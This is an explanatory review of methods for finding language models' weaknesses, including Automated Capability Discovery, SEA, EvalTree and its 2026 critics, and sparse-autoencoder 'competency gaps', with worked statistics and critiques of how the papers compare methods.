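One topic the search selected was Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. Gemini Pro, a Google model that ranked sixth on average in economics, came sixteenth on it. OpenChat-3.5, a small open model, rose from eighth to second. Because the models answered the same questions, the difficulty of those questions alone does not explain the changes in rank.

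Page views are a weaker guide to importance. The article on the late Permian extinction had 1.6 million views, but one of the resulting questions was about how far a carbon isotope ratio in buried sediment fell below normal. Many people may care about the extinction without needing that figure.

### Automated Capability Discovery: anything new

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, made novelty the main goal and looked for successes as well as failures. Their method uses one model as the "scientist" and another, or the same one, as the "subject".

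The scientist works from an archive that starts with trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. It receives a sample of the archive and writes a new kind of task as a short Python program, with two examples, instructions and a scoring method. It can revise the task up to five times based on the subject's results. The software uses embeddings to find the five most similar tasks in the archive, and GPT-4o decides whether the new one is "interestingly new". Tasks that fail this check do not enter the archive. The subject attempts each task five times and passes if it succeeds at least 60% of the time.

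With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 proposals produced 1,330 accepted tasks, which a clustering algorithm sorted into 25 groups, from legal drafting to recipes. The run cost $450, or about $0.34 per accepted task. The figure of about $0.10 a task that Lu and colleagues give is the cost per proposal.

GPT-4o failed about 143 of the tasks, or 11%, judging from the success rates for the 25 groups. It did worst on advanced mathematics, passing 54.8%, and passed every task in four groups, including legal drafting and recipes. It even failed some basic tasks. When told to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, it answered 10 instead of 12.

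The researchers could not automate the choice of striking examples. Crowdworkers marked about 37% of the tasks as surprising, too many to be useful, and the model's selections often differed from the researchers'. So they picked the examples by hand, as Marcus and Davis had done in 2020, although readers can inspect the full archive.

The results also depend on which model acts as the scientist. GPT-4o accepted 2,873 tasks as new when Claude 3.5 Sonnet took that role and the subject stayed the same. Many of the tasks were about topics such as quantum-inspired linguistics and communication with aliens. Such tasks broaden the search, but a developer may not learn much from a model's failure at a task that hardly any user would set.

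### SEA: factual errors on a budget

Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, searched for facts that a model does not know among 28.8 million paragraphs of Wikipedia, far too many to test in full. Their method, SEA (stochastic error ascent), aims to find material on which the model's error rate is as high as possible.

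The search begins with 40 paragraphs spread over 13 broad subjects. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about each paragraph and rewords them to make 25 per paragraph. If the target model gets more than half of them wrong, the software labels the paragraph a "source error". It then uses embeddings to find the paragraphs most similar to the source errors and draws the next 40 from those. It drops a source error if the target's average error rate is below 50% across the trail of similar paragraphs it led to. Twenty rounds produce 20,000 questions.

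This works only if a model's gaps in knowledge cluster by subject. They seem to, because the error rate climbed over the rounds when SEA chose the paragraphs but barely rose when the team chose them at random. Nothing else differed between the two tests.

### Are the comparisons between methods fair?

Song and colleagues report that SEA found 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery and 26.7% more than AutoBencher. Neither comparison tests the competing method on the task it was designed for.

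Automated Capability Discovery found between 3 and 13 failed tasks per model, while SEA found between 203 and 335 source errors, or paragraphs with mostly wrong answers, for each of the same seven models. The figure of 40.7 is the average of the seven ratios, but failed tasks and source errors are different units. Automated Capability Discovery also started from Wikipedia topics without access to the articles. More importantly, it rejects tasks that closely resemble earlier ones, while SEA deliberately looks for paragraphs that resemble earlier failures, so SEA will naturally find more failures that are similar to each other.

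The claim that SEA costs 599 times less per error probably mixes units as well. It relies on a cost of $0.006 per error for SEA. A 20-round search on GPT-4o cost about $41, or roughly $0.005 per wrong answer. The main comparison counts source errors instead, and dividing the same $41 by the 247 source errors gives about $0.17 each.

The comparison with AutoBencher is closer, since both methods wrote questions from Wikipedia and were measured by the share of wrong answers. SEA averaged 38% and AutoBencher 30%. However, AutoBencher wrote one set of 2,000 questions for all eight models, while SEA searched for a new set of 2,000 for each model. A shared set will usually contain fewer of any one model's errors. SEA also doesn't require topics to be important, so it can fill its sets with obscure facts.

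Searching for each model's errors separately doesn't guarantee that the errors are specific to that model, either. Song and colleagues gave each model the questions that SEA had found for the others. GPT-4o answered 60.3% of its own set correctly but only 56.2% of the set for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model. So some of the questions SEA found were ones that many models get wrong.

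## Splitting a benchmark score into skills, 2023 to 2025

Searches such as AutoDetect and SEA have to produce every question and a reliable answer to it. A developer who has already run a benchmark has thousands of scored answers and only needs to sort the questions into groups and compute the model's accuracy on each group. Researchers built several methods for doing this between 2023 and 2025.

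### From subsets of data to lists of skills

Researchers had already worked on a similar problem with image classifiers. Spotlight and Domino, two methods from the early 2020s, look for groups of similar inputs on which a model makes unusually many errors, without anyone naming the groups beforehand. *SEAL* (2022), a tool that also handles text, adds a step in which a language model labels each high-error group, because shared features are often harder to see at a glance in sentences than in photographs.

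Such labels usually describe what the inputs are about. *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a classifier that fails on white foxes with a model that fails at counting. The first problem concerns one subject, but many different tasks require counting.

QualEval, which Vishvak Murahari and colleagues first described in 2023, was an early attempt to list such skills automatically. In the version that Zeng and colleagues built for comparison with EvalTree, a language model reads a benchmark in batches of 20 items, lists the skills that each batch requires, and merges the lists until 20 skills remain. It then rates each skill's relevance to each item from 1 to 5. An optimisation program assigns every item to two skills to maximise total relevance. The skills on which the tested model has the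 lowest accuracy make up its weakness profile.

Moayeri and colleagues' method, Skill-Slices, takes the skills from worked solutions, because a question often doesn't show what solving it will involve. GPT-4o solves each item step by step and gives the skill used in each step several names, from broad to narrow. The team did this for 46,000 items from 12 benchmarks and obtained 128,000 different skill names, of which only 278 applied to at least 100 items. Pooling the benchmarks raised the number of usable groups by 51%, since a skill that is rare in one benchmark may also appear in others.

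The team checked the labels by mixing them with an equal number of unrelated skills and asking three other models which ones were relevant. These models accepted 94.1% of GPT-4o's labels, and people accepted 95.7% in a smaller check. The rate was about the same for questions GPT-4o answered wrongly, so a model can apparently label questions it cannot solve.

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three leading models of 2024, had overall accuracies within 0.4% of each other. Yet Gemini was on average 18% more accurate than the other two at computing molar mass and 19% less accurate at applying constitutional law. To test whether such differences hold for other questions, the team sent each question to the model that had done best on others in the collection that needed the same skills. This raised accuracy by about 3% over using any one of the models for every question.

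Both methods produce a flat list of skills, and someone has to decide how fine it should be. If "algebra" is one entry, a model's good results in arithmetic with symbols can hide its bad results in abstract algebra. If the list has thousands of narrow entries, most contain too few items to measure the skill, and the list doesn't show which entries are related. Skill-Slices reduces the problem by naming each skill at several levels of detail, but it doesn't determine which level best describes a weakness.

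### How EvalTree builds its tree

EvalTree, from 2025, keeps every level of grouping by arranging a benchmark as a tree. The whole benchmark is at the root, single items are at the tips, and in between are groups whose items become more similar toward the tips. Each branching point, or node, has a skill description. The software builds the tree in four stages.

1. A language model, GPT-4o mini by default, reads each item with its solution and writes a phrase describing the skill required. Its instructions tell it to leave out the details of the question, so that two trigonometry problems about different buildings get similar phrases.
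2. An embedding model turns each phrase into a list of numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm called K-means divides the items into groups, then divides each group again, and continues downwards.
4. The language model names the nodes from the bottom up. At each node, it reads the descriptions of the groups directly below and writes one phrase that covers them all.

K-means needs to be told how many groups to make. It places that number of centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats until little changes. EvalTree tries every number from 2 to 10 at each node and keeps the division with the highest silhouette score. For one point, this score is

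(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to the other points in its own group and b is the average distance to the points in the nearest other group. The score is close to 1 for a point that sits firmly in its group and negative for one that is closer to a neighbouring group. EvalTree averages it over all points. If no division has a positive average, the software stops dividing that group.

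The target model's answers are used only at the end, when the software computes the model's accuracy at every node. One tree can therefore be used for many models, and Bohacek and colleagues later ran EvalTree on MATH for five.

### When a low score counts as a weakness

Small groups often have low scores by chance, so EvalTree applies a binomial test. The user chooses a threshold τ, such as 55%. If a node has n items and the model got k of them right, the p-value is the chance of k or fewer right answers from a model whose true accuracy is exactly τ:

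p = Σ C(n, i) τⁱ (1 − τ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k.

By default, a node passes the test if p is below 0.05. Suppose a model got 16 of 40 items right at one node and 3 of 10 at another. With a threshold of 55%, the p-values are about 0.04 and 0.10, so only the first node passes, even though the model's accuracy is 40% there and 30% at the second. The lower score is weaker evidence because a model with a true accuracy of 55% would do that badly on ten items about one time in ten. At a node with five items, the smallest size EvalTree reports by default, the model would have to get all five wrong for the node to pass.

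A node enters the weakness profile only if it passes the test and every group directly below it with at least 20 items passes too. Otherwise, EvalTree moves down the tree and applies the same rule to the smaller groups. In the algebra example, the good results in symbolic arithmetic would stop EvalTree from reporting "algebra", and it would continue to "abstract algebra". Once EvalTree reports a node, it ignores everything below that node, so no item counts towards two weaknesses.

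This rule can also miss a weakness. Suppose the 40-item node divides into a group of 25 with 11 right and a group of 15 with 5 right. Their p-values are about 0.18 and 0.08, so neither passes. Because the larger group does not pass, EvalTree rules out the parent too, even though the parent's 16 right answers out of 40 are the strongest evidence of a weakness in that part of the tree. EvalTree will report nothing there unless a still smaller group passes.

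### Testing hundreds of groups

A limit of 0.05 allows up to a 5% chance of a false alarm per test, and a large benchmark produces hundreds of groups to test. Suppose a tree has 300 groups of at least five items, and the model's true accuracy is exactly 55% on each. The model has no weak skill relative to the threshold, but the test would still flag up to 15 groups as weak by chance, on average. The rule about larger subgroups would remove some of them. It doesn't help with groups that have no subgroup of 20 items, and those groups' scores vary most.

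Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the limit by the number of tests. With 300 tests, the limit would fall to about 0.00017, and a group of 40 items would count as a weakness only if the model got 10 or fewer right, rather than 16 or fewer. This correction would prevent nearly all false alarms but miss many real weaknesses.

EvalTree makes no formal correction. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the 5% limit does not hold for the tree as a whole and leave users to allow for this when choosing the threshold. That can work if the threshold is well below the model's usual accuracy. If the model's true accuracy on a group is 65%, it has only about a 0.1% chance of getting 16 or fewer right out of 40. But a low threshold also leaves out mild weaknesses, and users have no estimate of how many entries in the resulting profile are likely to be false.

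Testing many groups also makes the scores reported for the selected groups too low. EvalTree selects groups partly because the model did badly on their items by chance, so the model will tend to do better on new items of the same kind. A fair estimate requires items that weren't used to select the groups.

### Three assessments of the profiles

Zeng and colleagues divided MATH into 4,000 items for finding weaknesses and 1,000 for checking them. They compared EvalTree with QualEval and TextDiff. In TextDiff, a language model reads 50 failed and 50 successful items and suggests what the failures have in common. GPT-4o mini decided which of the 1,000 items required each reported skill. For lists of 1 to 20 skills, models were less accurate on the skills EvalTree reported than on those the other two methods reported. The same was true on a set of real chatbot requests.

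Llama 3.1 8B answered 48.7% of the held-out MATH items correctly. QualEval reported complex numbers as a weakness, but the model scored 44.4% on that skill, only 4.3 points below its average. EvalTree reported a narrower skill, working with polynomial equations and their complex roots, on which the model scored 16.7%. EvalTree's profile also included the properties of numbers in different numeral systems, where the model scored 46.5%, only 2.2 points below its average.

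Held-out items can show that a reported weakness is real, but not that the profile includes every weakness. To test that, the team simulated models with known weaknesses. They wrote down ten skills to serve as the weaknesses, such as solving polynomial equations with Vieta's formulas, which relate an equation's coefficients to its solutions. Then they generated right and wrong answers at random. An item that required none of the ten skills had a 70% chance of being answered correctly. In one version, each required skill multiplied that chance by 0.2, so an item that required one of the skills had a 14% chance and an item that required two had a 2.8% chance.

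Precision is the share of the items under the reported weaknesses that really involved a planted one, and recall is the share of the planted weaknesses' items that the profile covered. Both are averages over the listed skills, and F1 combines the two. With ten weaknesses reported, the results for that version were:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
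| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

QualEval missed almost none of the affected items because its categories were so broad, such as "Employing logical reasoning and problem-solving strategies". EvalTree was more precise and reported a skill that mentioned Vieta's formulas, but it missed about a fifth of the items. The experiment favours methods that describe skills, since every planted weakness was a skill that someone had put into words, whereas a real model may fail for reasons that do not match such skills.

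For the third assessment, the team used the profiles to choose training data. GPT-4o mini wrote 128 new problems aimed at the reported weaknesses, along with solutions, and the team trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. Its accuracy on MATH rose 3.7 points, from 48.7% to 52.4%. Training on problems written for mathematics in general raised it by about 1.5 points, and Zeng and colleagues describe the difference between these two improvements as a 2.5-fold accuracy gain. On DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science programming, the same procedure raised a small coding model's score from 29.2% to 36.9%. Training guided by EvalTree beat training guided by QualEval or TextDiff on both benchmarks.

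Exactly how the tree is built may matter less than these results suggest. The team also tried a standard algorithm that always splits groups in two. Training based on that tree reached 52.9% on MATH, slightly above the default version, but only 33.4% on DS-1000.

EvalTree was also the cheapest of the three methods. For a profile of 20 weaknesses on MATH, language model use cost about 20 times as much with TextDiff and 8 times as much with QualEval. TextDiff checks every item against every suggested weakness, and QualEval writes a reasoned rating for every skill on every item. EvalTree makes one request per item and one per node, however many weaknesses it reports.

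### An apparent weakness of GPT-4

On Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models, a user enters a request, reads answers from two models and votes for the better one. Zeng and colleagues built a tree from 44,230 of these requests and used the votes to rank 64 models at each node. At a node about inclusive and ethical communication in sensitive contexts, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked well below two much weaker models, Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B.

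The team read the requests and found that many asked for toxic content. OpenAI's automatic moderation tool flagged 19.5% of the requests at this node, compared with 4.7% across the whole collection. GPT-4 often refused such requests, and the voters preferred a model that complied. When the tool flagged exactly one of the two answers as toxic, voters chose that answer 86.8% of the time at this node, compared with 50.9% across the whole collection. The figure for the node could come from as few as 38 comparisons, since 33 out of 38 is 86.8%, but the gap is large.

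The tree was accurate, since GPT-4 did rank low at this node. But the voters treated refusing as a weakness, while it was correct behaviour by the standard GPT-4's developers were working towards. Learning this required reading the requests and answers, because it wasn't clear from the node's accuracy or label.

### Criticism in 2026

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, doubt that EvalTree's profiles hold up on new items. They built profiles on half of each of four benchmarks and checked whether the weak groups had the same order of severity on the other half. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the correlation between the two EvalTree rankings ranged from −0.87 to 0.42 across five models. On DROP, a reading test with arithmetic, it ranged from 0.50 to 1.00. Many of the values are round numbers such as 0.20 and 0.80, as happens when a ranking has only four or five entries,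 so no single figure is reliable. The groups were also more stable than one would conclude from the correlations, since the model's accuracy on them was below its average in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

Chen and colleagues argue that EvalTree groups questions by the similarity of their skill labels, which may not match how models succeed and fail. In their method, TIDE, a language model reads the questions and proposes ten ways to divide them, such as by topic or number of reasoning steps. TIDE then uses the scores of several models to choose among the ten. It favors divisions that make each model's results more uniform within groups, make the models differ more from one another, and produce groups of similar size.

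TIDE's correlations were between 0.70 and 1.00 in all 20 combinations. When Chen and colleagues had the software choose among the proposed divisions at random instead of using the models' scores, the correlation was 0.93, compared with TIDE's 0.94, so using the scores does not explain this stability. TIDE's minimum group size of 100 items, compared with EvalTree's five, probably accounts for much of the difference in stability between the two methods. Using the scores did help find larger weaknesses. The weak groups were 13.6 points below the model's average, compared with 1.5 points with random choice.

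Chen and colleagues also want to separate a model's own weaknesses from questions that are hard for every model. TIDE stops dividing a group once every model fails every question in it, because dividing it further can't make their results more uniform. But TIDE can still create such a group, because separating questions that every model fails from questions that every model passes makes each model's results more uniform. To know whether a weak group is specific to one model, a user has to check the other models' scores.

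Gupta, Wang and colleagues (2026) object in *CRAFT* that EvalTree gives each prompt only one skill. One legal question may require a model to cite the right statute, apply an exception and state the outcome, and a low score does not show which of these it missed. CRAFT uses a dataset in which experts wrote separate grading criteria for each prompt. It describes the skill behind each criterion and builds the tree from these descriptions. The 1,161 prompts in law and finance had 20,443 criteria in total.

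The team then repeated the training test with four small models. For each, they generated about 1,000 training examples in three ways, aimed at CRAFT's weaknesses, aimed at EvalTree's, or based on randomly chosen prompts. These are the average scores on 13 other benchmarks:

| Subject | Model | Random | EvalTree | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Qwen3-4B | 49.9 | 51.7 | 53.0 |
| Law | Qwen3-8B | 61.2 | 62.1 | 61.5 |
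| Law | Gemma-3-4B | 51.4 | 50.7 | 51.7 |
| Law | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 48.2 | 51.0 |
| Finance | Qwen3-4B | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.0 |
| Finance | Qwen3-8B | 44.1 | 43.5 | 45.1 |
| Finance | Gemma-3-4B | 38.4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| Finance | Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 36.0 | 42.5 |

EvalTree beat random selection in five of the eight rows and lost in three, with an average advantage of 0.7 points. CRAFT's average advantage was 3.1 points. This was a harder test than Zeng and colleagues' own, which used the same benchmark to find weaknesses and to supply the final exam. These results suggest that targeting weaknesses with EvalTree brings little benefit when the exam comes from a different benchmark. But each method's results seem to come from one training run per model and subject, so some of the small differences may be due to chance.

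Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also criticize the skill descriptions, arguing in *COMPREHEND* that they are too general to give a developer much information. COMPREHEND builds a tree from the bottom up. It pairs each prompt with a similar one and has a language model write the most specific request that both contain, then pairs those requests in turn until it reaches the root. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, a judge model scored how far the descriptions were true of the prompts beneath them and how much of the prompts' important content they kept. COMPREHEND scored 41.7 for truth and 39.1 for content, compared with 22.6 and 16.3 for EvalTree.

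The comparison puts EvalTree at some disadvantage. Balakrishnan and colleagues made it divide every group in two, although it normally chooses between 2 and 10 subgroups. EvalTree also prompts its language model to cover everything in the groups below, so a description may mention skills that only some of the items require, which lowers its truth score. Both scores are out of 100, and by that measure COMPREHEND's descriptions are far from complete too.

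### Limits of dividing by skill

A tree can contain only what the benchmark covers. If none of the hotel chain's test questions involves a stay that runs past the end of a month, the booking assistant's worst fault will not appear at any node, however well the software sorts the questions. A skill tested by only three or four questions will not appear in EvalTree's profile either. Methods that write new tests can cover what the benchmark leaves out, but each question costs more.

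A label also may not describe what makes an item hard. A question labelled "adding days to a date" may be difficult because the date is buried in a long email. If many questions with that label are hard for this reason, the model will look weak at adding days even though it can add them correctly. The labelling model may also have read an incorrect solution. MMLU supplies only final answers, so Zeng and colleagues used solutions written by GPT-4o mini, which they warn may contain errors.

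Items that need several skills make this worse. Moayeri and colleagues' 46,000 items have an average of about 15 skill names each, counting broad and narrow names separately. If a model makes one mistake on an item, its accuracy falls on all 15. Other models accepted 94.1% of the labels in the check, which shows that the skills were relevant to the questions but not that they caused the failures.

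*SkillEval* (Arda and Zheng, 2026) uses cognitive diagnosis models, a statistical technique from educational testing, to estimate a model's ability in each skill from its whole pattern of answers, given which skills each item requires. A model that fails items needing both algebra and geometry, but passes those needing only algebra, is probably weak in geometry. Estimates based on results from 3,811 models on 9,523 items predicted answers to unseen items better than average scores did. The estimates still depend on a language model having listed the right skills. Researchers can also avoid skill labels by breaking down the score according to the concepts active inside the model, or by sorting the failures by type of error.

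A more direct check is to test the suspected skill alone. Moayeri and colleagues generated simple questions that each targeted one skill, and models' accuracy on these questions agreed with their accuracy on the corresponding groups of benchmark items. For the date questions, a developer could remove the email and ask only for the sum. If the model then answers correctly, the label named the wrong weakness.

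## Splitting a score by the model's internal concepts, 2025 and 2026

EvalTree's skill labels may not match what goes on inside the target model. In December 2025, Bohacek and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Stanford University released Competency Gaps, a method that groups items by the target model's internal activity. It looks for concepts the model handles badly and concepts that benchmarks hardly test. A June 2026 revision covers five models.

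### From internal activity to labelled concepts

Each of a language model's many layers produces a list of numbers, often thousands, for every token of the text. Researchers moved away from interpreting these numbers by studying one neuron at a time because many neurons respond to a mixture of apparently unrelated inputs (Anthropic, 2023). For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

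A sparse autoencoder turns the list into a much longer one in which nearly every number is zero. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the usual form. If h is the model's list for one token, the autoencoder computes

z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂.

Here z contains one number for each feature, its activation, and the function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The second line rebuilds the original list from the features that are still active. Training adjusts the W's and b's to minimise

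‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (penalty for active features).

The squared difference measures how far the copy is from the original, and α sets the weight of the penalty for active features. Some versions replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, only 64 of 16,384 features could be active on any one token. Because so few can be active at once, each feature tends to specialise in something that recurs in text.

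Training doesn't name the features. To label one, software collects passages that strongly activate it, and a language model describes what they share. One feature of Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model from Meta, is labeled "English Premier League football discussions, especially about Manchester teams". Bohacek and colleagues call each feature a concept.

They used autoencoders that others had already trained. The one for Llama came from the interpretability company Goodfire and has about 65,500 concepts, of which 45,199 have labels. The one for Gemma 2 2B, a smaller Google model, has about 16,400, nearly all labelled. Running an autoencoder adds only a few percent to the computation an 8-billion-parameter model requires.

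### How the scores are calculated

The software first measures how active a concept c is on a question i. It adds up the concept's activation on every token and divides by the number of tokens nᵢ:

a(c, i) = (1/nᵢ) × Σ activation of c on each token of i.

Dividing by length keeps long questions from counting more than short ones. The concept's performance score is then the average of the item scores, weighted by activation:

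performance(c) = Σ m(i) × a(c, i) ÷ Σ a(c, i),

where m(i) is the benchmark's own score for the model's answer, from 0 to 1. Suppose a test has three questions and the concept is "dates":

| Question | Activation of "dates" | Item score | Activation × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 2 | 0.2 |

The model answered two of the three questions correctly, but its score for "dates" is 0.2 ÷ 1.0 = 0.2. Question A affects the score most because the concept is most active there, and question C has no effect.

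Coverage is a concept's total activation in a benchmark divided by the average total for all concepts. If "dates" has a total of 1.0 on these three questions and the average is 0.5, its coverage is 1.0 ÷ 0.5 = 2.

The software combines benchmarks by averaging their scores with equal weight, so a benchmark with one relevant question can affect a concept's performance score as much as a benchmark with a thousand. If the concept is never active in a benchmark, that benchmark counts as zero for coverage and is left out of the performance average.

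### What the benchmarks leave out

The five models are Llama, Gemma, Mistral 7B, Qwen3-4B and a version of Llama 8B trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They have between 2 and 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. The ten main benchmarks cover mathematics, factual questions, summaries, logic, everyday reasoning and social bias.

Most concepts had little coverage, but a few had very high coverage, including the one about Manchester football and one that marks the start of a new conversation. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept missing if its average coverage is below e⁻⁵, or about 0.7% of the average concept's. With Llama's autoencoder, 314 concepts were missing from the whole suite, less than 1% of the dictionary. They included "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements" and "The assistant explaining why it needs more information".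 All but one of the individual benchmarks missed at least 30% of the concepts, though a mathematics test, for example, doesn't need to cover football.

The team had Gemini 2.5 Flash pick out which of the missing concepts a benchmark ought to include. AGI Eval, a collection of exam questions, lacked the concept "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence". Social IQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, lacked "Instructions about how someone should behave or what qualities to embody".

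Some of the findings can be checked without looking inside a model. In SWE-Bench, a set of repair tasks from twelve software projects, the concepts "compilation" and "computer security" had some of the lowest coverage, and none of the twelve projects is a compiler or a security tool. In MMLU, low coverage for certain pairs of concepts, such as "Cuba" with "invasions or military conflict", suggested that the benchmark might have no questions about the Cuban Missile Crisis or the Arab Spring. A keyword search and a manual review confirmed that it has none. The team chose to report these successes, so they don't show how often such leads are wrong.

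At least one lead looks wrong. With the autoencoder for the DeepSeek-trained model, the concepts missing from the ten benchmarks include "mathematical reasoning and trigonometry", although one of the ten is MATH, which has plenty of trigonometry. The method normally measures activations only on the question, so a feature that responds mainly to worked solutions would seem to be missing even when the benchmark tests the skill thoroughly. The same may be true of "The assistant explaining why it needs more information", which describes something chatbots write but exam questions rarely contain.

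### The lowest-scoring concepts

For four of the models, Bohacek and colleagues give examples of the best and worst concepts across the ten benchmarks:

| Model | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Loops in programs; commitment to help | Politely rejecting requests; professional boundaries; cooking times; palindrome-checking code; the addition sign |
| DeepSeek-trained Llama 8B | Code for typesetting mathematics; the word "Alternatively" | Multi-digit numbers; boxed numerical answers; C# code |
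| Mistral 7B | Months of the year; automatic processes | Invention and innovation; vehicles and assembly |
| Qwen3-4B | Hedging; positive descriptions | Time-related words; code snippets; government and locations |

The method found weaknesses that researchers already knew language models had, with time, letters and arithmetic, and Bohacek and colleagues take this as evidence that it works. It is some evidence, since nobody told the software what to look for, but the list of low-scoring concepts is long enough that a reader who knows the literature will probably recognise something in it. Not all the models have trouble with time, since "Months of the year" was one of Mistral's best concepts.

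Concepts related to helpfulness scored high, while those related to refusing requests and setting boundaries scored lowest. Bohacek and colleagues suggest that this is partly because models are trained to follow instructions. However, none of the ten benchmarks was designed to test whether a model refuses the right requests, so the low scores don't show that a model is bad at refusing. Llama's low score for politely rejecting requests means that it gave wrong answers to questions on which that concept was active. Those questions may have been about offensive stereotypes, for example, which appear in two of the benchmarks.

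The large number of concepts about the assistant's conduct may also be due more to the autoencoder's training data than to the model. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3* describes an earlier autoencoder for Llama 3 8B, which the company trained on a large collection of chatbot conversations. An autoencoder trained mostly on encyclopedia articles would presumably have fewer concepts about chatbots.

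### When the questions are hard for another reason

Like a skill in EvalTree, a concept can score low because its questions are hard for some other reason. In the example, suppose question A is a compound interest problem that mentions two dates, and question B asks which of two dates is earlier. If the model gets A wrong because it cannot calculate the interest, "dates" still scores 0.2, although the model may handle dates perfectly.

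Comparing the model with others would help. Suppose that other models answer A correctly 10% of the time and B 90% of the time. Their expected score for "dates" is

(0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.90) ÷ 1.0 = 0.26,

so the target model's 0.2 is nearly normal. If the others instead got A right 90% of the time, their expected score would be 0.90, and 0.2 would point to a real weakness in this model, although not necessarily in its handling of dates. Bohacek and colleagues leave this kind of adjustment to future work.

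Whole benchmarks can cause the same problem. Gemma got only 5.3% of MATH questions right in the tests, so a concept that is active only in MATH will tend to score around 0.05 for Gemma, whatever the concept is about. This could explain why "boxed numerical answers" did badly for the DeepSeek-trained model, since mathematics benchmarks often ask for the answer in a box.

*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) also uses a sparse autoencoder for evaluation, to find narrow types of text on which two models perform differently. The autoencoder receives an embedding of each word in context, along with the probabilities that the two models assigned to that word. A passage that is equally hard for both models produces no difference, so difficulty alone is less likely to be mistaken for a weakness in one model.

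### What the cut-off selects

Bohacek and colleagues formally define a model gap as a concept with an average performance score below the same e⁻⁵, or 0.0067. This threshold is so low that if a concept is equally active in 100 questions from one benchmark and the model gets just one right, the concept scores 0.01 and does not qualify.

Yet Llama has more than 8,000 gaps by this method and Gemma has more than 10,000, or at least 18% and 62% of their labelled concepts, respectively. The models cannot be failing almost every question on that many well-tested concepts, because several of the benchmarks are multiple-choice and random guessing would score far above 0.0067 on those. Most of the gaps are probably concepts that are active in only a few questions, or only in a benchmark where the model gets almost nothing right.

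Chance alone can produce such gaps. A model that is right half the time has a 1 in 32 chance of failing all five questions in a set of five. If each of Llama's 45,199 labelled concepts were active in only five questions, about 1,400 of them would score zero by chance. A concept active in 50 questions would almost never score zero by chance.

Unlike EvalTree, Competency Gaps does not test whether a low score could be due to chance. Running many comparisons without a correction can produce false findings, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with a 2009 study. A team put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

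To list the worst concepts for the DeepSeek-trained model, Mistral and Qwen, Bohacek and colleagues used a more sensible filter, which required a concept to be active in at least five benchmarks and 50 questions. These lists are best read as rankings, since few concepts with that much data are likely to fall below the formal cut-off. The filter removes most concepts that score low by chance, but it doesn't account for hard questions.

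### Checks on the results

Bohacek and colleagues reran the analysis 100 times, each time dropping a random 20% of the questions in each benchmark. For Llama, the standard deviation (the typical distance of a result from the average) was 0.014 for performance and 0.025 for coverage. These are small, but any two runs shared most of their questions. For a simple average, dropping a fifth of the questions produces only about half as much variation as drawing a new set. Rerunning the analysis this way also doesn't reveal a bias that affects every run, such as a concept that is always active in hard questions.

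In another check, the team removed the questions most closely associated with the 100 best concepts, and the median performance score fell by 0.6%. Removing those associated with the 100 worst raised it by 1.3%. This suggests that the software works, but almost any method that separated right answers from wrong ones would pass the same check.

In a more informative check, Bohacek and colleagues replaced Llama's autoencoder with Gemma's. They ran the benchmark questions through Gemma, measured which of its concepts were active, and used these to break down Llama's scores. The themes were similar with both autoencoders. For example, one of the worst concepts was "Explaining time requirements and duration" with Llama's autoencoder and "Dates and numeric sequences" with Gemma's. Individual concepts did not match one to one, and the team claims agreement only on themes.

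This result makes the findings more believable but weakens one reason for using the method. Bohacek and colleagues prefer internal concepts to ordinary text embeddings partly because they want the categories to reflect the model under test. But if Gemma's concepts give a similar picture of Llama's weaknesses, much of that picture must come from the text of the questions and from which answers were wrong, so embeddings might produce it too.

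Finally, the team followed up one low-scoring concept of Qwen3-4B, "Foreign languages, names", with a small experiment. They gave the model a logic problem ten times with two unnamed people and ten times with the same people named Omar and Mahmoud. The model was right eight times without names and three times with them. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, and the experiment used only one problem. It also didn't test names like John and Peter, so the model may have been distracted by the presence of names rather than by their being foreign. Still, this is the right kind of follow-up because, unlike a concept score, it tests whether changing one thing changes the answers.

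### Would a new autoencoder produce the same concepts?

None of these checks involved retraining an autoencoder on the same model, which can change the concepts it finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. With about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both. They recommend treating the features as a useful way of dividing a model's activity, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

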